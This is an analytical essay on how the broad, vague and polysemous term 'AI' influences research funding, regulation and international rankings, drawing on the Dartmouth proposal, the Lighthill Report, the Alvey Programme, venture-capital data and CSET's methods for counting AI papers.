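# How the vagueness of the term AI shapes what gets funded and regulated

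## What the word AI covers and how its boundary is drawn

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the name of a research field and of the many kinds of software that have come out of it. The computer scientist John McCarthy coined the term in 1955. Governments now spend public money on AI, buy it for their armies and pass laws about it, and the systems they have in mind range from programs that estimate the shape of a protein to chatbots and machines that nobody has built yet. Because budgets and legal duties attach to categories, what counts as AI affects what gets funded and regulated. Research showing that one system is dangerous or useful can become a reason to restrict or fund a quite different system that is also called AI. This transfer of justification is sound when the two systems share whatever caused the harm or benefit, but sometimes they share only the name.

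### Four systems with one name

The linguist Emily Bender's encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists some of the technologies called AI, including chess programs, software that matches photographs of the same person, systems that calculate the likely shape of a protein, and large language models (LLMs), which generate text.

A classic chess program, like the one that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, searches millions of possible continuations and scores the resulting positions with a formula that its programmers largely wrote by hand. A face matcher learns from labelled photographs rather than following handwritten rules about faces. An automatic procedure adjusts the numbers in a neural network, which is in effect a very large formula, until two pictures of one person produce similar outputs and pictures of different people produce dissimilar ones. A protein-structure predictor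 such as DeepMind's AlphaFold learns from proteins whose shapes laboratories have already measured. Given a protein's sequence of amino acids, the units that make it up, it predicts their positions in space. A chatbot runs on a large language model, which learns from a vast body of text to predict which word is likely to come next. After further training to make its answers more helpful, it writes by repeatedly predicting the next word and adding it to the text.

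The two systems differ in how much harm their errors can do, as well as in how they work. An error in the protein predictor may delay a laboratory's work by some weeks, while an error in the face matcher can lead the police to arrest the wrong person.

Bender argues that the common heading is itself part of the sales pitch, since it suggests that a single technology does all these things and so must learn as flexibly as a person. Bender writes that they are separate systems, each built for its purpose, even where they use similar components. That goes a little too far, because one general-purpose chatbot now summarises, writes code, reads images and translates, and Bender lists translation software as a separate item. The similar components matter too. The 2021 version of AlphaFold and today's LLMs both rely on attention, an operation that computes how strongly each part of an input bears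 on every other part, and both run on the same kinds of chip. How much two AI systems have in common is a technical question, and the answer varies from pair to pair.

*A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) divides the systems that governments use into five classes. Hand-coded systems follow rules that programmers wrote. Glass-box and black-box systems learn their rules from data, but people can inspect the rules only in glass-box systems. The other two classes are general-purpose systems and agentic systems, which take actions as well as producing answers. The typology separates systems only when a technical difference between them affects something that matters to good government, such as whether a citizen can contest a decision. It therefore does not separate black-box models according to which of two common prediction techniques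 they use.

Rystrøm and colleagues also examined a sample of recent, highly cited papers in their own field, AI in government. They found that 31% of the papers motivated their work with a different kind of system from the one they studied, and 41% drew conclusions broader than the system could support. A typical mistake of the first kind would be to open with the dangers of opaque risk scores and then examine a rule-based calculator of benefit eligibility, which transfers the justification from one system to another. The sample covers academic papers, not laws or budgets, but if specialists with peer reviewers make these mistakes this often, it would be surprising if legislators did not.

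### Vagueness, polysemy and generality

Vagueness in the strict sense is probably the smaller part of the problem with the term "AI", although critics usually complain that the term is vague.

Most philosophers define a term as vague to the extent that it has borderline cases, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* entry. Almost everyone calls a car a vehicle, for example, but people disagree about an elevator. The benefit calculator is a borderline case of AI. It may contain thousands of interacting rules, more than any one official can keep in mind, but it has learned nothing from data. Some widely cited papers call such programs AI, while many engineers would call them software, and learning more about the code will not settle who is right.

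Besides being vague, the word "AI" is polysemous, which means that it has two or more related meanings and that a speaker and listener may each have a different one in mind. It can mean a research field with conferences that go back to 1969, the software now on sale, or a future machine with all the abilities of a person. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2019) notes that some proposed definitions describe a discipline ("the science of" something) and others describe an artefact. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025), a study of two waves of survey responses, raises the possibility that respondents who worried about decisions by AI may have been imagining an autonomous general intelligence, even though the questionnaire tried to direct them to present-day applications. The study did not measure what they had in mind, but if this conjecture is right, a legislator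 cannot tell from a poll majority for "regulating AI" which AI the majority meant.

A word is general when one meaning covers many unlike things. "Medicine" covers aspirin and chemotherapy, and that range doesn't make the word unclear. The protein predictor and the face matcher are very different, but both are central examples of AI on almost any definition, and the word has the same sense for each.

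Vagueness, polysemy and generality need different remedies. A drafter can reduce vagueness with a sharper line, such as a number. Speakers can deal with polysemy by saying which sense they mean. Generality can be reduced only by narrowing the category or dividing it into subcategories. Even if a parliament defined AI so exactly that no court ever doubted whether a given program fell under the definition, the law could still impose identical duties on a protein predictor and a face matcher.

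In *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, a November paper on public resistance to AI, Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) distinguish three kinds of indeterminacy. Referential indeterminacy means that people do not consistently use "AI" to refer to a single class of objects, so a protester or a minister can shift from a model to an app to a data centre to a speculative future system without noticing. Conceptual indeterminacy is the lack of agreed conditions that something must meet to count as AI. Ontological indeterminacy means that, in their view, the things called AI do not form one technological kind, and much of their unity comes from history, institutions and commerce. Luccioni and LaCroix add that none of the three logically entails the others. The three kinds correspond roughly to polysemy, vagueness and generality, closely enough for the comparison to be useful.

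They also claim that if "AI" does not refer to a unified class of technologies, policy to govern it must fail. This seems too strong. "Food" and "vehicle" do not refer to unified classes of technologies either, and legislatures regulate both, usually by setting some general duties and then dividing up the category. But if AI is not a unified class, a single set of duties for everything called AI will fit some of its members badly.

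Their best example supports this more modest conclusion. Developers can help detect breast cancer from medical images with an LLM or with a small, efficient model built with XGBoost, a method that combines many simple decision trees. The task is the same, but the environmental impact and financial cost differ immensely. If a health minister announces that AI detects cancer, the statement is true of both models, and the public can't tell from it which one they will be paying for.

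### Four ways to define AI in law

Anyone who drafts a law on AI has to fix its scope somehow, and most attempts fall into four kinds:

- By human likeness: AI is a machine that does what would call for intelligence in a person.
- By technique: AI is software that uses particular methods, such as machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from data.
- By capability: the law covers systems that can do a wide range of tasks or that pass some level of power, often with the amount of computation used in training as a stand-in.
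- By effect on people: the law covers software that makes or shapes decisions about someone's job, loan or benefits, whatever the method.

Each kind of definition has its own difficulty. Defining AI by human likeness depends on what intelligence is, which is disputed. Bender asks whether a system counts as AI if it can do something that only people could do before, or only if it can do anything that people can do. The chess program meets the first test, and perhaps nothing that exists meets the second. *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (2019) found that policy documents leaned towards comparison with humans, which suits hypothetical future machines better than the systems already in use. A list of techniques is easier to apply, but someone has to decide how long the list should be. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) recounts that, during the drafting of the European Union's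 AI Act, some argued for a broad definition that also covered other software and others for a narrow one limited to specific techniques. A compute threshold is precise, but it measures an input to training rather than the danger itself. Definitions by effect ignore the technique, so a law on automated decisions covers the benefit calculator even though a law on machine learning would not.

### Who draws the line, and why

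People with money or freedom at stake have reason to care what counts as AI. The sociologist Thomas Gieryn studied a similar, older case in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (1983). Philosophers had long tried, without much success, to find the feature that separates science from everything else. Gieryn instead looked at how scientists themselves draw the line when they address the public and politicians. He found that they attribute selected qualities to science, choosing those that make it look better than some rival or neighbouring activity. He called this boundary-work.

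Drawing a boundary around science has three uses. Scientists can extend their authority into territory that others hold, as the Victorian physicist John Tyndall tried to do against the clergy and the engineers. He called science empirical and useful when contrasting it with religion, and theoretical and pure when contrasting it with mechanics. Scientists can also expel rivals. In the early nineteenth century, Edinburgh's anatomists argued that phrenologists, who judged character from the bumps on a skull, were not scientists, and the city's leading phrenologist failed to get a university chair. Finally, scientists can protect their autonomy by blaming people outside the boundary for bad consequences.

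Gieryn's example of protecting autonomy involves both regulation and funding. In the early 1980s, Reagan administration officials feared that the Soviet Union was strengthening its forces with American science. In August 1982 the Department of Defense blocked about 150 of the 626 papers due at an optical engineering conference in San Diego. The next month a National Academy of Sciences panel published a report arguing that the government should leave university research unrestricted, because universities produce basic knowledge rather than recipes for hardware and open scientific communication had contributed very little to Soviet gains. The panel also noted that American technological leadership rests on a scientific foundation, and that federal funding of universities had levelled off some fifteen years earlier. It distinguished basic from applied science much more clearly when discussing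 control than when discussing support.

Science is both pure and applied, so both of the panel's descriptions were true, and interests help to explain when it used each one. Gieryn does not accuse the panel of bad faith. A software firm today could describe its product as AI to investors and as ordinary statistics to a regulator, and both descriptions might be defensible if the product is a borderline case.

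AI researchers draw such lines among themselves too. For *Thinking science with thinking machines* (2015), Steve Hoffman observed two AI laboratories in one American computer science department between 2004 and 2007. One built programs that reason by analogy, mostly with federal money, including defence grants. The other worked on information search and had ties to advertising, entertainment and venture capital. Each had its own idea of "real AI", by which the other's work did not qualify. Hoffman traces this to ambiguity about both what intelligence is and how to reproduce it in a machine.

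Boundary-work does not always succeed. Tyndall advised the British Board of Trade on lighthouse lighting for some sixteen years, insisted that the question called for more fundamental research, and lost the argument to the engineers.

Lucy Suchman (2023), in *The uncontroversial 'thingness' of AI*, observes that people often argue about whether AI is good or bad but hardly ever about whether it is a single thing. In a passage that the education writer Stephen Downes reproduces, Suchman attributes AI's appearance of being one definite thing to "a strategic vagueness" that suits the people who promote it. Journalists, policymakers and members of the public who are unsure what the term refers to assume that somebody else knows. Once AI looks like a settled thing, it is easier to attract investment in the techniques behind it. On this account, even hostile criticism helps AI look like one thing,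 because arguing over its dangers takes that for granted. Suchman accepts that the techniques exist and have spread, and proposes examining particular ones, where they are and what they do.

"Strategic vagueness" depends on listeners assuming that a word has a definite meaning, even if they couldn't say what it is. It has little to do with borderline cases. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) comes closer to naming this mechanism. It distinguishes innocent polysemy, the ordinary flexibility of words, from strategic polysemy, where speakers benefit from keeping several meanings in play. One form is "glosslighting", which means using a technically redefined term to evoke its familiar meaning while remaining free to retreat to the technical one. One of the paper's examples is "agent", which in everyday speech means something that has purposes and may be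 responsible for what it does. In an "agentic" product, as the paper describes it, a program generates text, calls other software, stores the results and repeats until it meets a stopping condition. A company can let customers assume the everyday meaning and, if anyone objects, claim only that its product runs this loop.

LaCroix and colleagues use "strategic" for the foreseeable effects of ambiguous words and the incentives that reward them, even where each speaker sincerely means one thing. Their definitions are inconsistent, since an earlier passage ties strategic polysemy to what a speaker intends to communicate. The reading based on effects and incentives is more useful for budgets and statutes. Hundreds of people vote on a law with different intentions, and the money can go to a technology that the evidence was not about, whatever they meant.

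LaCroix and colleagues, like Suchman, are weakest on how the word affects decisions. They assert that such language influences funding priorities and regulatory agendas, but they argue it mostly from examples such as "hallucination" and "reasoning", with less about "AI" itself. They do not follow a particular budget or bill to see whether different wording would have changed it. It might not have, since an official may understand what is on offer and still want it.

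### A test that can fail

Whether the word made a difference is something to check decision by decision, with four questions:

1. Which technology carries the risk or benefit that people invoke?
2. Which technology gets the money or the rule?
3. Is there a technical link between them, or only the shared name?
4. Would a narrower word have changed the decision?

To find which technology a claim about AI is based on, one has to go back to the study or incident behind it. To find which technology is being funded or regulated, one has to read the budget line or the clause on scope, since a press release may describe either loosely. If the two technologies are the same, the claim was not transferred to a different technology, and the breadth of the word "AI" did not affect the decision.

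When evidence about one system is used to justify funding or regulating a different one, the inference is reasonable if the feature that produced the harm or benefit is present in both. Bias can carry over between quite different systems. A face matcher trained mostly on photographs of light-skinned people will tend to make more mistakes with everyone else, and a hiring model trained on a company's past appointments can go wrong for the same reason. Rystrøm and colleagues add that even a hand-coded rule, with no learning involved, may disadvantage women on maternity leave if it refuses benefits to anyone out of work for more than six months. Evidence of discrimination by one automated system can therefore be a fair reason to regulate another. Opacity carries over less well. Nobody can read the inner workings of a neural network, but that is no argument against a calculator whose rules anyone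 with the code can read.

The hardest question is whether a narrower word would have changed the decision, because it asks about something that did not happen. The evidence is indirect, such as an earlier draft with tighter wording, a similar decision made under another label, or funding that continued after the label changed. Often it will support only a probable answer. Suppose a legislature responds to wrongful arrests after face matching by requiring every AI developer to register, including laboratories that build protein-prediction models, which have no bearing on the arrests. If the sponsors had already tried and failed to pass a bill on face recognition alone, the broad word probably got the law passed. If they had the votes for either version and chose the broad one because they wanted a register of the whole industry, a narrower word would have changed very little.

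## How the name won and lost research money

Research funding is the oldest case for testing the four questions, because the first known use of the term "artificial intelligence" is in a grant application.

### The Dartmouth proposal

In August 1955 John McCarthy, an assistant professor of mathematics at Dartmouth College, and three colleagues asked the Rockefeller Foundation to fund a summer of research. The colleagues were Marvin Minsky, a mathematician at Harvard; Nathaniel Rochester, who managed information research at IBM; and Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories, who had founded information theory. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) called for ten people to spend two months of 1956 working from the conjecture that one could in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a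 machine to simulate it.

They listed seven topics that had little in common technically. These included how to program a computer to use language, "neuron nets" (networks of simplified brain cells), and how to measure the amount of calculation a problem requires, which is now the subject of complexity theory, a branch of theoretical computer science. The list also included machines that improve themselves, the forming of abstractions, and the idea that creative thinking is competent thinking with some randomness added. Only the conjecture connected these topics, so the new name described an aim without specifying the methods.

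McCarthy later gave two reasons for choosing the name "artificial intelligence". The first appears in *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987), a short memoir. McCarthy and Shannon had been collecting papers for a volume on related subjects, and Shannon, who did not want to seem arrogant, ruled out any title that suggested machine intelligence. The volume came out as *Automata Studies*. McCarthy found many of the papers pedestrian, and for the summer project he wanted "to nail the flag to the mast". The second reason appears in his review of *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, a collection of essays by sociologists and philosophers. McCarthy wanted to avoid association with cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines that the mathematician Norbert Wiener had founded. He thought its concentration on analog feedback, the continuous self-correction that keeps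 a steering mechanism on course, was misguided. He also wanted to avoid having to accept Wiener "as a guru" or argue with him.

The name "artificial intelligence" probably did not win McCarthy the Rockefeller Foundation's grant. He requested $13,500, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center (McCarthy remembered $15,000), and Robert Morison, the foundation's director of biological and medical research, offered $7,500 for five weeks. In his letter, Morison called the subject "this new field of mathematical models for thought", said it was hard to grasp, and described the grant as "a modest gamble". The foundation had also paid for some of Wiener's work in the 1940s, so it was willing to fund cybernetics. It would probably have been just as politely hesitant about a proposal for a summer of automata studies.

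The name may have mattered more after the Dartmouth summer. McCarthy admitted that the summer produced little, since most people came for short periods, nobody did any real joint work, and no report followed. But when McCarthy and Minsky told Jerome Wiesner of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1958 that they wanted to start an AI laboratory, they met enthusiasm instead of the blank stare McCarthy would otherwise have expected, which he attributes partly to Dartmouth having named the subject. The name was a handicap at IBM, which by McCarthy's account turned against AI in 1959 and stayed that way until about 1983. Rochester's enthusiasm for AI probably hurt his career there. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who had brought one of the only two sets of results from working programs to Dartmouth, went on calling their research "complex information processing" for some years and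 did well without the new term.

Large-scale funding came from the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA. In the same review, McCarthy attributes this to good timing, since ARPA had new money just as the AI researchers were ready to ask for it, and to the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider. Around 1960 Licklider argued that the military was building large command-and-control systems without supporting the basic science behind them, and ARPA offered to create an office and a budget for him to run. The office considered AI one of several relevant areas of computer science. The need for command systems thus became a reason to fund AI, but because Licklider's argument was that both drew on the same science of computing, it would have worked as well if AI had gone by another name. McCarthy thought that AI would have grown much more slowly in the United States if its founders had needed to persuade the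 physicists and biologists on ordinary grant committees.

### Lighthill's three categories

In Britain the AI researchers did have to win over such committees. Donald Michie started the main group at Edinburgh in 1963. Its chief sponsor was the Science Research Council, which funded most university science. By the early 1970s the council was receiving a growing number of applications labelled AI, and Edinburgh was pressing it to buy an expensive American computer. The senior people at Edinburgh were also quarrelling. Howe, who later led the department, says in *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University* (2007) that the council commissioned an outside review because it had heard about the quarrels.

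The reviewer was Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician known for his work on fluids, who had no background in AI. According to Lighthill's papers, the survey took him thirty-nine working days, for which he charged £12.60 a day (Agar, 2020, *What is science for?*). The council published the survey in 1973 with four replies, and together they are usually called the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

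Lighthill sorted the work called AI into three categories. Category A, advanced automation, aimed to replace people in particular tasks, such as reading printed characters, translating between languages and proving theorems. Category C was computer-based research on the central nervous system, such as models of the visual cortex or of how people process language. Category B connected the two, and the letter stood for both "bridge" and "building robots". Lighthill used "robot" to mean a device that mimics some human functions, such as coordinating hand and eye, but does no useful job in a person's place.

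Categories A and C had clear and quite different aims. Lighthill grouped A with computer science and control engineering, and C with neurobiology and psychology. He thought that if these were the only categories, they should have separate grants and departments. The case for a single field called AI therefore depended on B, which had the most discouraging results. Robots needed a great deal of computer time just to tell apart everyday objects of markedly different shapes.

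Lighthill thought the general cause of disappointment was the combinatorial explosion. A program with thirty options at each step faces 810,000 possible sequences after four steps and more than 650 billion after eight, so simply searching them will soon overwhelm any computer. The programs that worked avoided this by storing a lot of human knowledge about one narrow problem. DENDRAL, for example, worked out the likely structure of a molecule from mass spectrometer readings. Their reliance on such knowledge counted against the hope of general methods, which distinguished AI from ordinary engineering. Lighthill also compared AI with an automatic landing system for aircraft, built with classical control technology. The British authorities were already convinced that its failure rate was below one in ten million.

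Lighthill expected the field to break up over the next twenty-five years. Robots that did practical work would join category A, those that helped explain the nervous system would join category C, and the rest of category B would lose its prestige and then its funding.

This is an unusual kind of boundary-work, because Lighthill abolished a field while leaving its members inside science, whereas the scientists Gieryn studied pushed their rivals out. The result came largely from his definitions. If a robot counts as advanced automation as soon as it is useful, and as brain research as soon as it explains something, then category B can hardly succeed on its own account. For example, Lighthill greatly admired a program by Terry Winograd of MIT that conversed in English about blocks on an imaginary table. He granted that it had succeeded as a robot, but concluded that its main contribution was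 to the study of human language, which belongs to category C.

AI researchers objected to Lighthill's categories themselves. McCarthy wrote, in a review that Agar quotes, that once one takes the categories seriously, most people in the field "lose intellectual contact with Lighthill immediately". *Lighthill 17 years on* (Michie, 1990) defines AI as the area where the study of computation and the study of cognition meet, which makes category B the field and A and C two varieties of it. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist who wrote one of the four replies, thought that the B should have stood for "basic". But Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, broadly agreed with Lighthill's conclusions, and Michie himself had drawn a very similar map in a report for the council in the mid-1960s. It showed a dumbbell with automation at one end, brain research at the other, and a question mark on the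 bar between them. Michie and Lighthill disagreed about whether the work in the middle was worth funding.

Interests also influenced Lighthill's verdict, though nobody bought it. Agar traces the verdict to Lighthill's career-long principle that the best research stays close to practical problems. He also shows that the council gave initial direction to a report that it presented as independent. Michie adds that the council already had a review of the subject from its own computing committee, published in June 1972, which picked out machine intelligence for more support. The council's chairman, Brian Flowers, had read that review in draft and then commissioned Lighthill on a personal basis.

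The argument soon affected funding. In February 1973 Edinburgh lost the project behind FREDDY, a robot that could assemble objects from a heap of parts. Michie describes a wholesale shut-down, after which most of the trained researchers found places overseas. His own department was hit hardest, so he was not a neutral witness, but Howe, who stayed and prospered, also describes a massive loss of confidence that lasted a decade. Howe reports less damage than Michie does, however. A university committee kept AI research going in a single department, which over the next ten years produced Edinburgh Prolog, a programming language that strongly influenced Japan's national computing programme of the 1980s.

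Lighthill's harshest criticism was of general-purpose robots. He thought that categories A and C had some respectable achievements, and he praised the programming languages that had come out of AI work. Yet people lost confidence in AI as a whole. Between 1968 and 1973, Michie's department had produced nearly eighty papers, books and theses, on the theory of computation and the design of programming languages as well as on robots. The combinatorial explosion was a problem for both the robots and some of this other work, such as general theorem-proving, but it was no argument against the programming languages. So the justification for cutting robot research probably did transfer to other work because they shared a name. It is harder to say whether a narrower term would have saved much. The robot project was the direct target, and the council would have had to consider the cost of the computer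 and the quarrels at Edinburgh whatever the work was called.

### The same work under another name

The events that followed are the nearest thing to an experiment on the label. In 1982 the council's successor reviewed the area again, partly because of the Japanese programme, and in 1983 the government launched the Alvey Programme, a large information technology collaboration between firms and universities. Its AI part was called "Intelligent Knowledge-Based Systems", or IKBS. Arnold, a consultant who studied the programme, calls the programme the major UK policy for AI of the 1980s.

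Accounts differ on who avoided the name "AI". Michie blames officials and their academic advisers from outside AI. Policy@Manchester's *To every thing there is a season* (2018) attributes the change to the leading AI academics, who wanted to escape the taint of Lighthill's review and also disliked "expert systems", the looser label then in fashion. Either way, the change is evidence that people who knew the funding system thought "AI" would cost them money, but it is weaker evidence that they were right. Howe thinks the effect of the review had already worn off by then because of successful applications. In the same year, the Edinburgh department set up a body to sell its expertise to industry and called it the Artificial Intelligence Applications Institute. The institute broke even from the outset and reached an annual turnover of just under £1 million.

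The new label affected which research fitted. Under Alvey, the academic staff of Howe's department grew from four to fifteen, and IKBS had room for vision, speech and natural language as well as programs built on expert knowledge. But according to Michie, it was hard to fit machine learning in without openly departing from Lighthill's legacy. A system that learns its own rules from examples does not fit easily under a heading about putting human knowledge into a computer. Michie had a stake in this because he advocated such methods. If his account is correct, the narrower term changed decisions and put the branch of AI that would later matter most at a disadvantage.

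Lighthill was still defending the old boundary in 1982. When two Cambridge colleagues recommended strengthening AI at Edinburgh that year, he wrote to the head of the research council to complain of people who wanted AI "to dabble in the neurosciences", which were prospering, at the expense of British industry, which was doing less well.

### Big data becomes AI

The second collapse came in the late 1980s, when expert systems disappointed their buyers. The usual story is that researchers then stopped appealing to human intelligence and concentrated on making better software. Katz (2017) recounts this story in *Manufacturing an Artificial Intelligence Revolution* but finds it misleading because it treats "AI" as the name of one thing that failed and later came back. In Katz's view, the label's meaning had changed by the time it returned. In the 1970s it mostly meant programs that manipulate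 symbols and logic, and in the 1980s much of the press attention went to neural networks. By the 2010s companies were using it for statistical analysis of very large datasets, which they had until recently called "big data".

Katz traced the timing by counting mentions of the two phrases between 1980 and 2016 in Factiva, a database of news and other publications. In the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*, "artificial intelligence" was briefly popular in the mid-1980s and began to climb again only in the late 2000s. Across all sources, the steepest rise came in 2013, after "big data" and "machine learning" had become popular. Katz also found that the share of papers mentioning "artificial intelligence" at NIPS, the leading machine learning conference, roughly doubled between 2005 and 2015. Over the same period, technology companies were hiring from that community. Katz lists eleven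 academics who went to lead AI laboratories at Google, Facebook, Apple, Amazon and Uber, including Geoffrey Hinton, with 58 NIPS papers, and Yann LeCun, with 17.

The counts show that the word spread among people who had long been doing machine learning under that name, but they cannot show that nothing else changed. The NIPS count includes any paper that uses the phrase in its abstract or main text, even in passing. Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, also improved greatly in these years. Katz answers that enthusiasts for neural networks were already telling a story about faster computers in the 1980s. That is true, but the story could have been premature in 1988 and correct by 2013. Today's language models came out of this work, so "big data under a new name" is too dismissive a description of what the companies were buying.

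Katz's own evidence also weakens the idea that the name brought in the money. Google, Facebook and Twitter were sponsoring NIPS before the use of "AI" peaked at the conference, because they wanted the tools, so the label seems to have followed the commercial interest. Its effect is easier to see among people further from the technology. Katz quotes a technology executive who noticed in 2014 that the phrase had gone from slightly alarming to routine within a few months, and had even come up in a Facebook earnings meeting.

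*Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence* (Galanos, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 specialists working in Britain, mostly conducted between 2017 and 2019, as government interest was growing. The specialists acknowledged that they disagreed about what AI is. Many said that hype could harm their work by raising expectations they could not meet, and many of the same people admitted making slightly exaggerated promises to secure funds. Some shaped their proposals to fit the government's strategy at the time. Twenty-five interviews cannot show how common these practices are, and shaping a proposal may mean anything from adding a fashionable word to the title to changing the research.

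### What the label was worth to startups

In 2019 MMC Ventures, a London venture capital firm, examined 2,830 European startups regarded as AI companies and found no evidence in about 40% of cases that AI was material to what the company offered. It also reported that startups in the AI category raised 15% to 50% more in a funding round than other technology companies.

These figures don't quite prove deceit, though they are widely quoted as proof of it. In many cases third-party databases had classified the startup as AI, and the founders may have claimed nothing, though some founders elsewhere have since faced fraud charges over AI that did not exist. The premium may not be due to the label either. Companies that really do machine learning have to pay for scarce engineers and a lot of computing, so they may ask for more money. Isolating the label's effect would require comparing the 40%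 with similar firms that nobody called AI, which the headline range does not do. MMC also invests in such companies and stands to gain from a reputation for identifying the real ones. Even so, it seems likely that some money went to ordinary software because a database had classified it as AI.

### What a loose name kept together

The vagueness of the term may also have helped AI researchers. In *One of the Biggest Problems in Regulating AI Is Agreeing on a Definition*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, O'Shaughnessy (2022) argues that researchers have little need for legal precision. On this account, vague definitions attracted funding to a broad set of problems and held the research community together while opinions about the most promising approach changed dramatically. The 2016 report of Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence likewise suggested that the lack of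 an agreed definition had probably helped the field grow.

The Alvey episode supports this. A name tied to a method, such as "knowledge-based systems", goes out of date when the method changes, and may exclude the new method in the meantime. The Dartmouth name described an aim, so it could cover Newell and Simon's reasoning programs in 1956 and neural networks sixty years later. A funder that wants to support a goal without knowing how anyone will reach it has good reason to prefer the vaguer name.

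The history of neural networks fits less well with the argument that the loose name kept the community together, because the researchers who brought about the change of method largely did without it. By Katz's figures, no more than about a third of the papers at NIPS in any year mentioned AI, and the conference grew up around machine learning and computational neuroscience. These researchers spent the lean years with a narrower name and their own conference, and their work was called AI again once they had succeeded. O'Shaughnessy may still be right about the continuity of university departments and journals, which are easier to keep going under a name that does not commit them to a technique.

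Drawing the boundary at all meant losing some things, including contact with psychology, at least in Britain. Michie argues that after Lighthill separated the engineers from the students of the mind, British engineers tried to build expert systems by interviewing experts about how they worked. Psychologists could have told them that practised skills become automatic and that people can then no longer describe them. Michie says the systems that made money instead derived their rules from records of the experts' decisions. Japan's programme and others outside Britain made the same mistake, so Lighthill was only partly to blame.

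The other loss began soon after Dartmouth. Operations research, the use of mathematics to plan things like production and transport, shares a good deal with AI, above all the problem of searching for a good solution among too many possibilities. In a passage reprinted in Mirowski's *McCorduck's Machines Who Think after Twenty-Five Years* (2003), Simon recalled that in the decade after 1955 people applied the tools of both fields side by side to management problems. After about 1960 the two fields separated, and whole generations trained in one knew little of the other's techniques.

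## How counting rules decide who leads the AI race

In 2017 China announced that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. Universities, companies and think tanks have since published many rankings that compare China with the United States and Europe, mostly by counting papers, patents or dollars. Counting AI papers requires deciding which papers are about AI. Lighthill used his own judgment for such questions, but people who rank countries have a computer apply a rule to tens of millions of papers, and the choice of rule can change the result.

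### What researchers and policy documents call AI

For *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice*, P. M. Krafft and four colleagues studied how people define AI. They ran two surveys of AI researchers in 2019, one with 98 respondents and the other with 86, and read 40 documents on AI policy and ethics that governments, companies and non-profit groups had published since 2017. They sorted the definitions with a typology from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, which classifies each one by whether it concerns thinking or behaviour, and by whether it compares the machine with people or with an ideal, such as correct reasoning or success at a set task. Definitions that appeal to an ideal are functional, because they describe what the system is supposed to achieve.

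In the first survey, only 18 researchers wrote their own definition of AI, and 13 of them gave a functional one. Because so few had answered, the second survey asked everyone to choose among four ready-made definitions, and 65% chose a functional one. About a third of the researchers preferred a definition that compares AI with people. The policy documents leaned the other way, with 57% of their definitions emphasising that comparison. Another 15 of the 40 documents made recommendations about AI without defining it.

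Researchers agreed more about examples. Among them, 93% classed Siri as AI, 80% classed automatic number-plate readers as AI, and 74% said the same of software that compares a suspect's face with booking photographs. None chose binoculars. They were more divided over the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, which 60% called AI.

Krafft and colleagues infer from the human-like definitions in policy documents that policymakers may worry too much about future machines. They coded the definitions in the documents but not the concerns expressed in them, so their data cannot show whether documents with human-like definitions discuss the future more. One of their examples suggests the inference may be wrong. In *Algorithms in decision-making*, a report about software already in use, a British House of Commons committee defined AI as statistical tools that simulate elements of human behaviour. Existing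 software can do some things people do, such as reading number plates and recognising faces, so a comparison with people does not exclude today's systems.

Earlier fieldwork in Seattle by three of the same researchers supports the worry better. City employees did not regard number-plate readers or booking-photo software as AI. If Seattle passed a law on "AI" and left its staff to apply it, they might well exclude these two systems, which most researchers would include.

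### Three ways to find an AI paper

People can define AI differently and still agree on nearly every case. *AI Definitions Affect Policymaking* (Murdick, Dunham and Melot, 2020), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank, tested how far this holds for research papers. It compared three methods of identifying AI research among English-language articles from 2010 to 2019. One searched for more than a hundred terms associated with AI. Another, from the publisher Elsevier, also started from keywords but used machine learning to weigh them. CSET's own method used SciBERT, a language model trained on scientific text. It learned from arXiv, where researchers post papers and tag them by subject, and then predicted which articles elsewhere those researchers would have tagged as AI.

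The keyword search found 1.08 million AI articles, Elsevier's method 1.42 million and SciBERT 1.73 million. Only 504,000 articles appeared in all three lists, or 18.8% of those that appeared in at least one. Because the lists differ so much in length, the overlap could not have exceeded about 62%. Among the most-cited 1% of articles, it was still only 32%.

Murdick and colleagues recommend SciBERT, which scored on average 68% better than the other two methods at telling AI papers from the rest. But they scored all three against arXiv's subject tags, which SciBERT had been trained on. Its score therefore shows how well it reproduces the judgment of people who post on arXiv, which may be the best available but is still one community's view of AI.

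Three years later, CSET repeated the exercise with more data. *Identifying AI Research* (Schoeberl, Toney and Dunham, 2023) compared four methods on papers published since 2010. Of the 5 million papers that at least one method identified as AI research, all four agreed on about 595,000, or 12%. China's share of the AI papers ranged from 35% to 44% depending on the method, while the American share was 13% or 14% under all of them. China therefore published more AI papers than the United States under every method, but the size of its lead varied.

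The keyword search recognised half of the papers from leading AI conferences. A method that relies on the subject categories of Microsoft Academic Graph, a large database of papers, recognised 44%, and a successor to the SciBERT model recognised 81%. Not every miss was a mistake, because the conference papers included a study of Silk Road, an anonymous online marketplace, which few people would call AI research.

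### Overtaken in 2018, or in 2025

The number of papers is a crude measure, so analysts often look only at the most-cited papers of each year. In March 2019 two researchers at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, forecast that China would pass the United States in the top 1% of AI papers by 2025. A year later Murdick and colleagues found that China had already done so in 2018.

In *China May Overtake US in AI Research*, Cady and Etzioni fitted a straight line to each country's share over the five years to 2018 and extended the lines until they met in 2025. CSET found the crossing in data that ran through 2019, without forecasting. CSET had China ahead in 2018, the last year Cady and Etzioni studied, so the two teams disagreed about the present as well as the future.

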